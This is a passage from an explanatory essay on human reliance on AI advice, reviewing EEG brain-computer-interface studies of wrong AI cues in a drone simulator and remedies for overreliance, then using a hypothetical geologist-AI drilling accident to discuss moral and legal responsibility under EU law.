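The study tested only one task with one model, and the researchers strengthened the agent's leanings so that they could measure the effect. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as 86% against 50%, but it matters more for the borderline result on the final recommendation.

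The agent may also have helped the analysts avoid serious errors of method. Three of the 50 who used it made such errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without an agent. The 11 were less experienced on average, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the agent.

People don't follow AI advice on everything. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. The researchers recruited three groups of 150 people, who discussed the decision with ChatGPT, discussed it with another person, or decided alone. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave. Groups of this size could miss a small effect. The advice may have had little influence because most people already have some idea of how generous they want to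 be, whereas few have a settled preference about how to weight farm data.

### Misleading cues in a drone simulator

A linked pair often has only seconds to decide. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to wrong cues at that speed, and whether a passive BCI could protect a group from them, in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work and employs one of the authors.

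Seventeen people wore a virtual-reality headset and an EEG cap while a simulated drone flew over open country. Each trial went as follows:

1. An object came into view on the ground, and a marker appeared over it. The marker was red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it didn't.
2. The participant had about two and a half seconds to press "target" or "non-target". The researchers had warned participants that the AI was imperfect and that they should make their own decision.
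3. The participant rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

Half the trials took place in daylight and half in simulated night. The main results come from the night trials in which the cue was wrong. Baker and colleagues call this condition "deception", but the published averages imply that about 83% of the cues at night were right. Someone who always copied the cue would therefore have scored about 83%, almost the same as the average participant's 84.5%.

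When the cue was wrong, the average participant was right only 43.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers simulated groups of eight by combining different participants' recorded answers, but the majority answer was no better, at 42.6%. Majority voting works when people make different mistakes that cancel out, and here the cue had pushed everyone towards the same mistake. Weighting votes by participants' own confidence ratings raised accuracy to 54.4%.

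Baker and colleagues then ignored the button presses. They trained a classifier for each participant on EEG from the first 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, and combined the classifiers' answers, weighting each by the classifier's confidence. For groups of eight, the combined answer was right 68.3% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but it covers only the cases where the cue is wrong. A rule that departs from the cue more often will do better in those cases and worse when the cue is right. Baker and colleagues give separate right-cue results for most of their rules but not for the brain-signal rule, so the two approximate figures below are calculated from that rule's overall accuracy.

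| Rule for combining answers | Cue right | Cue wrong | All night trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of two people | 91.7% | 46.5% | 84.5% |
| Brain signals of two people | about 85% | 60.7% | 81.2% |
| Majority of eight people | 99.0% | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Brain signals of eight people | about 96% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Brain signals and confidence of eight people | 99.6% | 63.2% | 93.3% |

In groups of two, the brain-signal rule reduced overreliance by raising underreliance, and accuracy fell overall. In groups of eight, the drop in overreliance outweighed the rise in underreliance. The best rule combined brain signals with people's answers and confidence ratings, and it beat the majority whether the cue was right or wrong. Baker and colleagues did not report results for one person, the case that matches a linked pair, and the worse results in groups of two than in groups of eight aren't encouraging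 for that case.

The researchers also predicted, wrongly, that the brain-signal rule would beat the best person in each group. On wrong-cue trials, the best person was right 82.6% of the time. A team can't be sure in advance who that will be, but it could record who resists bad cues, which would cost less than eight EEG caps.

### Whether the brain kept the right answer

Baker and colleagues propose that the visual system registers what the object is within about 0.3 seconds, and that the wrong cue overrides this only later, when the person weighs the evidence and chooses a response. If so, the early brain signal would still contain the right answer even when the person pressed the wrong button.

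Baker and colleagues' best evidence is that when participants followed the wrong cue, EEG from the back of the head, averaged over many trials, still differed between targets and non-targets. Signals from the front of the head, which the researchers associate with noticing conflict, were weaker when people followed the wrong cue than when they resisted it.

But the targets and non-targets were different 3D models, so they would probably produce different signals in the visual cortex even in someone who didn't know which were targets. The difference shows that the visual system was working, not that the brain had recognised a target and then abandoned the right answer.

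It is also possible that the classifier needed to detect only the participant's doubt, not the object itself. Baker and colleagues trained it to predict whether the participant's answer was right, but a group vote has to be "target" or "non-target". The simplest way to turn the prediction into a vote is to reverse the participant's answer whenever the classifier expects a mistake. One result fits this reading quite well. When participants reported very low confidence, they were right about 31% of the time, so reversing every one of their answers would have been right about 69% of the time. The classifier was right about 68% of the time.

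The paper's descriptions of which signals the classifier used also conflict. In one passage, the most useful night-time signals are those over the frontal and motor areas, which would suggest effort and uncertainty. Other passages and the table of selected signals point mainly to signals at the back and sides of the head, about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared. The explanation based on preserved vision can be right only if the second account is correct.

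A more basic problem is that Baker and colleagues apparently applied each classifier to trials it had trained on. They chose its settings with proper cross-validation, which means testing it on trials it hadn't learned from, but then ran the finished classifier on all of the participant's trials. A flexible classifier can partly memorise its training examples, so the 68.3% is probably too high, and it is impossible to say by how much.

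The sample is also much smaller than the paper's statistics suggest. Baker and colleagues base their confidence in the team results on more than 11.7 million simulated decisions. But there are only 24,310 ways to choose eight people from 17, and many of these groups overlap heavily because they all draw on the same small pool. Each participant saw only about 25 wrong cues at night. The simulation gives precise results for these 17 people but provides little evidence about how others would behave. No group worked together, and nobody received help from the BCI during the task.

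### Fast cues and slow cues

A second paper, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), fixes the training problem by scoring the classifiers only on trials not used to train them. It uses the same drone task, always at night, to compare two kinds of AI cue.

| | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after the marker appears | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| How often the cue is right | 78% | 90% |
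| People's accuracy when the cue is right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the cue is wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Classifier's accuracy when the cue is wrong | 70.1% | 75.8% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that a fast cue causes "blind compliance", whereas a slow one lets people form their own impression first and then causes a conflict between that impression and the cue. Combining brain signals with button presses raised the accuracy of groups of eight from 74.2% to 81.8% when fast cues were wrong, and that of groups of four from 85.9% to 92.8% when slow cues were wrong.

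The slow AI was also more reliable, but that probably doesn't explain why people resisted its mistakes better, since we would normally expect people to trust a more reliable adviser more. The delay may have worked more simply than Baker and colleagues suggest. Anyone who pressed the button within 0.9 seconds had answered before the cue arrived, so it couldn't have influenced them.

The slow-cue results are also hard to reconcile. When the cue was wrong, groups of eight voting without brain signals were always right, but individuals were right only 61.1% of the time. At that rate, six or seven of the 17 participants would be wrong on a typical trial, and more than a thousand of the possible groups of eight would have a majority who were wrong. The researchers weighted votes by speed, but that is unlikely to have corrected all of these groups. One possible explanation is that missed deadlines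 counted as errors for individuals but not as votes in groups. If so, some of the people who seemed to follow the slow cue had run out of time.

Baker and colleagues' method could not have captured the conflict that the slow cue caused, although they say it did. Their EEG recordings stop 0.8 seconds after the marker appears, and the slow cue arrives at 0.9 seconds at the earliest, so the classifier used only brain activity from before the cue. Its 75.8% result is better evidence that a passive BCI can pick up some of a person's own first impression if the AI's answer comes later.

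The two papers almost certainly used the same participants, so the second is probably not an independent replication of the first. Both studies recruited 20 people and kept 17, including 10 women, with a mean age of 24.2 years and a standard deviation of 5.04. The papers also give the same ethics approval number.

### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

Most of the remedies below come from experiments with on-screen advice, and only the last uses brain signals. None of the experiments compares all the remedies on the same task.

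| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | Probably a modest reduction | May increase it | Time for two answers |
| Delaying the advice | Reduction in the drone task | No increase in the drone task | A second or more per decision |
| Paying for right answers | Small reduction | Likely to increase it when advice is mostly right | Money |
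| Feedback on past answers | Promising but uncertain | Could reduce it | Needs known answers |
| Explanations | No reliable reduction | Unclear | Reading time |
| Passive BCI | Large reduction in simulated groups | Increase in groups of two | EEG cap, training and false alarms |

The easiest measure to arrange is asking people for their view before the AI agent gives its own, which Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend for experts, according to Mediafax. Their data suggest that this would help only partly, since analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Those analysts had formed their views unprompted, so they may have held them more firmly than people who answer because a computer requires it.

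The opposite danger is that people cling to their first answer. In an experiment by Kong and colleagues, online workers answered before they saw the AI's response, then gave that response only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so answering first may not have been the cause. Even if answering first changes no decisions, it records what people thought before they saw the advice, which is needed to measure how often they were right to switch.

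Delaying the AI's cue can protect a person's first impression without requiring them to answer twice. In the drone task, people with the slow cue did better both when it was right and when it was wrong. Based on the figures in the table, if both cues had been right 78% of the time, overall accuracy would have been about 84% with the slow cue and 79% with the fast one. This assumes people would have treated a less reliable slow cue in the same way. However, a device that has to stop a seizure can't wait a second, and a one-second delay would be very awkward for a robot arm that needs continuous guidance.

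Financial incentives had a modest effect. Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, which made people slightly more willing to say that they didn't know, though still far less willing than people without AI. In one experiment, people with money at stake also asked for the AI's advice much less often. In the next, 853 people could not choose whether to receive advice. The incentives still improved accuracy among those who received it, apparently because they overrode it more.

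The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so asking for less of it and overriding it more often could only help. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the same caution would mostly make people miss correct answers. Incentives would help with such an adviser only if they made people better at telling good advice from bad, and an experiment in which all the advice is wrong can't show whether they did.

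Feedback has a better chance of improving discernment, as Berger and colleagues' review tentatively suggested. But someone must know the right answer soon enough for the person to learn from it. The farm analysts could not have received this kind of feedback on their choices of method, because both options were defensible.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from explanations. The coin-flip study suggests one reason. The agent's explanations were honest and long, but they gave people arguments to adopt rather than grounds for doubt. An explanation makes a bad argument easier to spot, but it doesn't help much when the argument is good and one-sided. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should argue for both options, which seems sensible when both are defensible. When one is wrong, a skilful argument for it could lead people to reject good advice.

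*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself. Participants divided a pension among eleven products, saw a recommendation from one of two older GPT models, and could then revise their choice. Some saw only the recommended percentages, while others also saw a paragraph explaining them. This design can show whether the explanation moves people closer to the recommendation, but some of the recommendations would have to be bad to show whether it helps people tell good ones from bad ones.

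An AI system could also stay silent when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compares an AI that advises on all eight tasks with one that advises on six. The experimenters told participants with the second AI that it would speak only when its input was likely to help. All the advice was correct, so the experiment tests whether silence makes people more willing to accept good advice, which would reduce underreliance. In real use, the same effect could increase overreliance, because people might reasonably assume that an AI that chooses when to speak is right whenever it speaks.

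Baker and colleagues propose using a passive BCI as a source of "implicit dissent". If a person's answer agreed with the AI's but their brain signals suggested that they disagreed, the system would pause or ask them to think again. Nobody has yet tested such a prompt on people while they work, and its value would depend heavily on how often it interrupted them unnecessarily.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and the person accepts 850 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. A BCI that flagged 70% of the wrongly accepted answers and only 10% of the rightly accepted ones would raise 42 useful flags and 85 mistaken ones. If the system automatically reversed every flagged decision, it would introduce about twice as many errors as it corrected. If it only asked the person to look again, most of the mistaken flags would take a few seconds each to check, though the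 person might learn to dismiss flags without looking.

For a linked pair, it may be more promising to record the same signal before the AI's answer arrives, as happened unintentionally in the slow-cue condition because of its timing. If the person has time to press a button before the answer arrives, though, the button press would record their own view more clearly, because it doesn't depend on a decoder that could make errors.

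## Who answers for a joint decision

Suppose the geologist and the AI system from the well example are deciding whether to drill. Neither would drill alone, because each puts the chance of success at only 43%. The software multiplies their odds, gets 88% and prepares to start the rig. The screen shows "Drilling: 88%", and the geologist has three seconds to press a stop button but doesn't press it. The rock turns out to be hard, the drill bit shatters, and a fragment injures a worker.

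Asking who is responsible for the injury can mean at least four things:

- **Who caused it?** In the simplest sense, people cause an outcome if it would not have happened without them.
- **Whose decision was it?** People own a decision or a statement if it expresses what they think or value.
- **Who deserves blame?** People are blameworthy if they did something wrong and had enough control and knowledge to do better.
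- **Who is legally liable?** The law can make people pay or punish them, sometimes without any blame. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite that they could not have prevented.

Looking for the cause does little to narrow down who is responsible. If either the geologist or the AI had decided alone, the rig would have stayed off. The rule for combining their figures mattered just as much, because averaging them would also have kept the rig off. So whoever chose to multiply the odds also helped cause the injury.

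### Control and knowledge

A person is usually to blame for a result only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen the result. *When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) shows how a brain-computer interface (BCI) complicates both conditions. In one example, Sam punches Alex during an argument and claims he didn't mean to. Few people would accept this, since people normally control their arms and know what a punch does. Bob makes the same claim after punching Alex with a robot arm that moves when he vividly imagines a movement. Bob may have pictured the punch without deciding to throw it, or the BCI's decoder may have mistaken some other signal for a command.

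A brain-computer interface (BCI) can weaken the user's control because it is hard to master, because the brain states that trigger it can occur involuntarily, and because its software partly determines what happens. Someone who imagines throwing a cup can normally still keep hold of it, but with a BCI, imagining the throw may be enough to trigger it. The user also has less knowledge of what will happen, because they can't always predict what the device will do with a given signal.

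The geologist had even less control than Bob because the geologist never tried to send a command. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* uses the philosopher Alfred Mele's test, under which a movement is an intentional action only if the person's intention accurately represents it and the person guides it as it happens. The geologist intended to assess a site, not to start a rig, and guided none of the rig's movements.

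Knowing that a link is unreliable can also increase a person's blame for using it. Rainey and colleagues compare the user to an untrained driver, who can fairly be criticised for deciding to drive but not for choosing the wrong gear. They think the reason for taking the risk matters. In their example, Nina needs a brain-controlled wheelchair for everyday life, while Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally hits a bystander, Rick's accident seems worse because he had no need to take the risk. A geologist who uses a link at work fits neither description, because they could live without it but might lose their job if they refused. In that case, the employer made most of the choice.

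*Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that people who depend on BCIs may seem to deserve more blame and punishment than others because of factors beyond their control. For example, two people might imagine hitting a rival with equal vividness, but only the one with an arm controlled by a BCI would hurt anybody.

### The person as the user of a tool

The simplest answer is that the geologist is responsible, as a driver would be for a crash. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a literature review, cites ethicists who compare BCI users to drivers, dog owners and parents. It also cites a survey by Nijboer and colleagues in which most BCI researchers agreed that users are responsible for the actions and messages they produce with a BCI.

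This view ensures that somebody always answers for the decision, and it gives that person a reason to train properly and to stop using a faulty device. It also doesn't require the user to control every movement. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) quotes the ethicist Gerd Grübler, who argues that people are responsible for how they use a device over time, rather than for one isolated event. If the geologist knew that the link had misread their confidence the week before and kept using it, they could be to blame even if they could do nothing useful in the last three seconds.

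But a car, unlike the AI, has no view about where to go. A driver who turns left has chosen to turn left, whereas the geologist's own assessment was against drilling. The geologist couldn't check a seismic survey in three seconds, or tell from "88%" that the figure relied on the AI's view of the rock. The tool view is a good reason to hold the geologist responsible for using the link carelessly, but a poor reason to hold them responsible for a decision they didn't make.

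### The person and the AI as one agent

If the AI were part of the geologist's mind, as the extended mind thesis allows, the 88% would be the geologist's own judgement. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) considers how such devices would affect responsibility. It counts someone as a moral agent if they can choose freely, can work out what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and are motivated and able to act on their conclusion.

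They then imagine devices that change whether a person meets these conditions. Riku can't tell when he has upset people, but a smart helmet reads their emotions for him. When he wears it, others can fairly expect him to notice and respond. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes shows him vivid images of events that never happened. He comes to believe them and bases moral decisions on them, so he can no longer deliberate properly.

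As Riku's case shows, this view is appealing because it explains how a device can make a person responsible for more. We already expect drivers who wear glasses to read road signs they couldn't read without them. Likewise, if the geologist had used the AI for years, knew its record and routinely relied on its figures, it might be fair to treat a mistake in those figures much like a lapse in the geologist's own memory.

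Telakivi and colleagues count Riku's helmet as part of the agent but treat Jari's enhancer as something outside him that gets in his way. They defend the difference by arguing that a moral agent consists of whatever provides the capacities for moral agency. That may be a reasonable definition, but it means investigators would have to decide whether the AI helped or hindered the geologist before they could decide whether it was part of the geologist. Telakivi and colleagues also cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink's point that the main questions about responsibility are the same whether a device is part of a mind or merely influences it.

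They suggest that responsibility in the harmful cases depends on whether the person chose the device and knew its risks. This test is more useful for the well case, because an inquiry could find out what the company told the geologist and whether it let them refuse.

### Answering as a pair

The geologist and the AI might also share responsibility, or the pair might be responsible as a group. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that it makes sense to hold groups responsible as well as their members. If all the members acted reasonably, blaming only individuals may leave nobody to answer for a bad group decision, and the group then has little reason to change its procedures. The well could be such a case. The geologist was right to doubt the rock, and even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong one time in 20 when it is 95% confident.

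A company that makes a bad decision can pay compensation, replace its directors and change its rules. The linked pair has only the geologist's money, so if a court assigned half the responsibility to the AI, the worker might get only half the compensation. Holding the pair responsible would help the worker only if an insurer or a company covered the pair's liability, and then the insurer or company would be the one answering for the decision.

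### Makers and employers

The supplier of the software and the drilling company made most of the choices that determined the outcome. The supplier chose to multiply the odds, and the company set the threshold at 50%, which is sensible if a failed well only wastes money but far too low if hard rock can injure someone. They also chose the display and the three-second limit. Unlike the geologist, they had months to test these choices and could have learned from many wells. They can also buy insurance, which spreads the cost of an injury.

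The law already makes manufacturers pay for some harm without proof of carelessness. A 2024 EU directive on product liability extends this to software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective. A wrong answer may not be enough to show this, because even a well-calibrated system will be wrong in 12% of the cases where it is 88% confident.

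It can also be hard to say which company is responsible. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, give the example of an implant that uses electrical stimulation to improve memory. Responsibility for it is spread among the patient, the surgeon, the algorithm's developer and the system's operator.

Making suppliers pay for every accident might keep useful devices off the market. This is a serious objection when the device is an implant that lets a paralysed person speak, but a weak one when it is a drilling company's link. A company that can't afford to compensate the workers its link injures probably shouldn't use one. In the well case, the company and the supplier are more responsible than the geologist, unless the geologist knew about a problem and ignored it.

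### Whether anyone is left to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine keeps learning while people use it, sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. The manufacturer can't predict what such a machine will do, and the operator can't control it, so neither meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

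The pair's decision to drill was predictable, even though someone who knew that both members opposed drilling would not have expected it. Anyone who knew the rule and the four input figures could have worked out the 88% with a short calculation, and the supplier should have tested what happened when the members were confident about different things. A gap in responsibility is more plausible if the AI had changed its own way of judging rock since the last test.

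Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replies that gaps depend on human choices, not on the complexity of the machine. People decide whether to release a system nobody understands, and they can first assign someone to answer for it. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the problem is real but consists of several gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who accepted a duty to prevent the harm. Compensating the injured worker, for example, would not explain why the rig started.

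Sometimes nobody is to blame because nobody did anything wrong. Just as a patient can die after a properly performed operation, a carefully designed pair can be unlucky. The worker would still need compensation, but this case doesn't require a new theory of responsibility.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, in which people blame someone who had little control. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly and stalled the aircraft. They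 were easy to blame, even though reliance on automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

The geologist's stop button could create a moral crumple zone, because not pressing it looks like approval. The company could test whether the geologist had real control by putting other competent geologists in front of the same display and counting how many stop the rig in time. If hardly any do, having the button is not a good reason to blame this geologist. But if the display had shown a clear warning about the rock and the geologist had been watching a film, the geologist would deserve some of the blame.

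### How people divide the blame

People's judgements about AI assistants show some of the imbalance that Elish describes. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose AI system warned of hazards by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The system was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Another 194 people read about a crash involving a similar warning system without AI. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the system were, from −100 to 100.

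The table shows how the average ratings changed when the system was active instead of inactive.

| | Driver | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI system, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Non-AI system, crash | −17 | −14 |

When the driver avoided a crash, participants gave the active AI about as much credit as the driver. After a crash, they gave the AI much less of the blame, still rating the driver 68 points higher. Bahrami suggests in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* that people apply looser standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine. It made no difference whether the AI used a voice or a vibration. Participants described the AI as a tool even while holding it partly responsible.

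They also weren't dividing a fixed amount of responsibility. When the driver avoided a crash, the AI gained 137 points but the driver lost only 43. A court that must divide compensation into shares totaling 100% can't follow this pattern.

Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with a mechanical tool. The evidence is strong for the warning system's own responsibility ratings, which rose with AI and fell slightly without it. It is weaker for the driver's ratings, because the 17-point drop with the non-AI system, though not significant in the main statistical model, was not much smaller than the 28-point drop with AI. The scenarios also left the driver in charge, so people might be more lenient towards a geologist whose answer had merely been pooled.

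People who use BCIs may disagree with those who judge them about who is responsible for what a BCI does. The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes a German survey by Schmid and colleagues that found strong support for holding BCI users responsible. In another study by the same group, users tended to deny responsibility for actions that failed or did harm. *What is it like to use a BCI?*, an interview study, found that users felt they had produced an output when it matched what they had in mind. This pattern could be self-serving, but it could also be partly accurate, since an output that doesn't match is more likely to be a decoding error.

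### Words the AI completed

A sentence can do harm through its meaning, and listeners treat it as evidence of what the speaker thinks. Maslen and Rainey therefore separate responsibility for producing a sentence from ownership of its content. Suppose a man knows that his speech implant sometimes produces sentences he didn't intend, but he leaves it on during a meeting, and it produces one that insults a colleague. He may be to blame for leaving it on, but not for the opinion the sentence expresses, because he doesn't hold it.

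Maslen and Rainey argue that a user owns a sentence if they would endorse it as fitting their character after reflecting on it and on the device's part in producing it. If it doesn't fit, the user must be able to give other reasons for endorsing it. The account doesn't require the sentence to match what the user planned to say word for word, because people often start a sentence with only a rough idea of how it will end. A speaker can also adopt words that someone else supplied, as when people tell a friend, "You took the words out of my mouth."

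People partly learn what they think by hearing what they say. If an implant produces a fluent sentence saying that its user would rather stay at home, the user may come to agree. Maslen and Rainey recognise this danger, so they ask users to take the device's influence into account. But users can't do this well if they don't know which words came from the language model.

Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, imagines someone at a long conference talk who thinks, "When will this end?" In one version the thought is involuntary, and in another the person thinks it deliberately but means to keep it private. In both, the person's speech implant says it aloud. The device has worked as designed, but the person never chose to speak. The audience would probably hear an insult, even if the person was only hungry or eager to ask a question.

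Rainey's remedy is a "first listen", in which the user hears each sentence privately and can block it before anyone else hears it. Maslen and Rainey doubted that continuous speech could include this step and instead proposed a way to stop the device mid-sentence. Speed is the main obstacle. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that people in conversation often leave gaps of only a few hundred milliseconds between turns. A first listen would therefore be too slow for most casual conversation, but the delay would be justified before a patient refuses an operation.

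*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) addresses the worry that language models take control from users. Because current decoders make mistakes, a language model that corrects them usually brings the output closer to what the user meant, so limiting it could leave users with less control. A model that finishes sentences for users saves them time but takes away some control. The paper recommends letting users choose the balance for each situation and confirm important messages with a distinct signal, such as an attempted hand movement.

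Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, cannot speak because of ALS. He used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to draft answers to questions on the social network X, and readers noticed how polished the answers were. Smith told MIT Technology Review, in a message that CAFE quotes, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

CAFE describes Grok as turning Smith's thoughts into sentences, but also explains that Smith used his implant to move a cursor and select Grok's suggestions. He could therefore reject a draft before posting it, as a manager can reject a letter an assistant wrote. That makes his claim of responsibility convincing. Whether he also owned every phrase depends on how carefully he read the drafts. CAFE notes that an invented detail in a message about medical treatment could have serious consequences.

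Smith would like a model that learns from his past writing and answers with his opinions and style. Maslen and Rainey allow that a predicted sentence could count as the user's own if the user had written and endorsed similar words before. This seems right for a habitual greeting but doubtful for an opinion, because a model trained on old messages could keep repeating a view its user had abandoned.

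### What the law covers

*Volition and control in law and in brain science* explains that criminal responsibility in common-law systems generally requires a guilty mind. The geologist didn't intend to hurt anyone, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on an offence based on carelessness. Rainey and colleagues see another problem in legal definitions of an act, which refer to a willed movement of the body that someone steering a wheelchair through a BCI doesn't make. They want lawmakers to broaden the definition.

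*Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* cites Bublitz and colleagues' view that the law already attributes misconduct through a BCI to its user. Few judges would acquit someone who deliberately ran over a rival using a BCI just because no muscle moved. The definition causes more trouble in the geologist's case, because the geologist neither moved nor decided to start the rig.

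Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The later date would probably apply to AI in a medical implant.

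Article 14 is written for an overseer who is outside the system and checks its output. In a linked pair, the overseer's own brain signals help produce the output. The geologist could stop the rig but couldn't disregard the AI's answer, because the screen never showed it separately. Knowing about automation bias would not have helped the geologist much in three seconds either. The article also doesn't settle who compensates the worker.

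EU data protection law comes closer to addressing decisions that are formally a person's but are made in practice by an AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a loan applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and the agency would not have to.

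Suppose a bank links a loan officer to an AI system and pools their answers. If the officer's input changes the result in only two of every 100 applications, a rejected applicant could argue that the AI effectively made the decision. If it changes 40, the decision isn't solely automated, and Article 22 probably doesn't apply. But the officer may not know which 40 they changed, and may be no better able to explain a rejection than the lender who used SCHUFA's score. Article 22 is even less likely to protect the injured worker, because the decision to drill wasn't a decision about the worker.

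Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov argue that the GDPR and the AI Act fail to deal with AI that interprets brain signals. They say the GDPR protects recorded data, whereas the main danger comes from interpreting brain signals in real time. They propose that the law recognise such interpretations as a separate class of data. They seem to underestimate the GDPR, since the court in SCHUFA applied it to a probability that an algorithm had inferred. They argue more convincingly that current law doesn't clearly divide responsibility between a person and an AI that produce a result together.

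UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology addresses brain devices directly and, according to Khajehnejad and colleagues, emphasises dignity, freedom of thought, privacy, accountability and safeguards throughout a device's life. UNESCO recommendations guide governments but don't bind them, and a general call for accountability doesn't determine whether the geologist, the supplier or the drilling company should pay.

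### What a record has to contain

Without a record of how the pair reached its decision, the people involved could each blame somebody else. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend designing speech implants so that auditors can separately examine the evidence from the brain, the language model's expectations and the rule that decides what to output. The same principle would work for the rig. An investigator would need at least the following:

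| What to record | In the well case | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded signal | The brain recording and the decoder's reading of it | The decoder misread the geologist |
| Confidence | 95% for water and 45% for soft rock | The geologist was badly calibrated |
| The AI's input | 45% and 95%, plus the survey and software version it used | The survey was out of date, or an update had made the AI worse |
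| Combining weight | Equal weight, even prior odds and a 50% threshold | The rule or the threshold was unsuitable |
| Chance to veto | Three seconds, with only "Drilling: 88%" on the screen | The geologist could not realistically have objected |

Small differences in this record could shift most of the blame. The geologist might have been only 5% confident of soft rock when the decoder reported 45%. With the correct figure, the pair would have been 50% confident of soft rock and about 47% confident of success, so the rig would have stayed off. Most of the blame could then fall on the decoder's supplier. Or the company's files might have shown that nine in ten sites had water and nine in ten had soft rock, as in the earlier version of this example. Allowing for those prior odds would have kept the rig off. In that case, the decoder worked perfectly and the fault lies with whoever set up the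 rule.

A log of the decoder's output isn't enough to detect the first of these faults, because it would show 45% whether or not the decoder was right. The system also needs an independent check, such as occasionally asking the geologist to enter their confidence by hand. A single record can't show whether 88% was reasonable. If the pair had drilled 100 wells at that level of confidence, about 12 should have failed. If 30 had failed, the company should have noticed the problem before anyone got hurt.

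The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and will require the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't specifically require the logs to record how much weight a person's brain signals were given or how long the person had to object.

Detailed records also create risks for the person they describe. Brain recordings can reveal more than the decision required, such as how tired or distracted the geologist was, and an employer could use them against the geologist. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov want users to be able to see how a system interpreted their signals and to veto the result. If the geologist had the same access to the log as the company, it would be harder for the company to cite the unpressed stop button without mentioning the three seconds.
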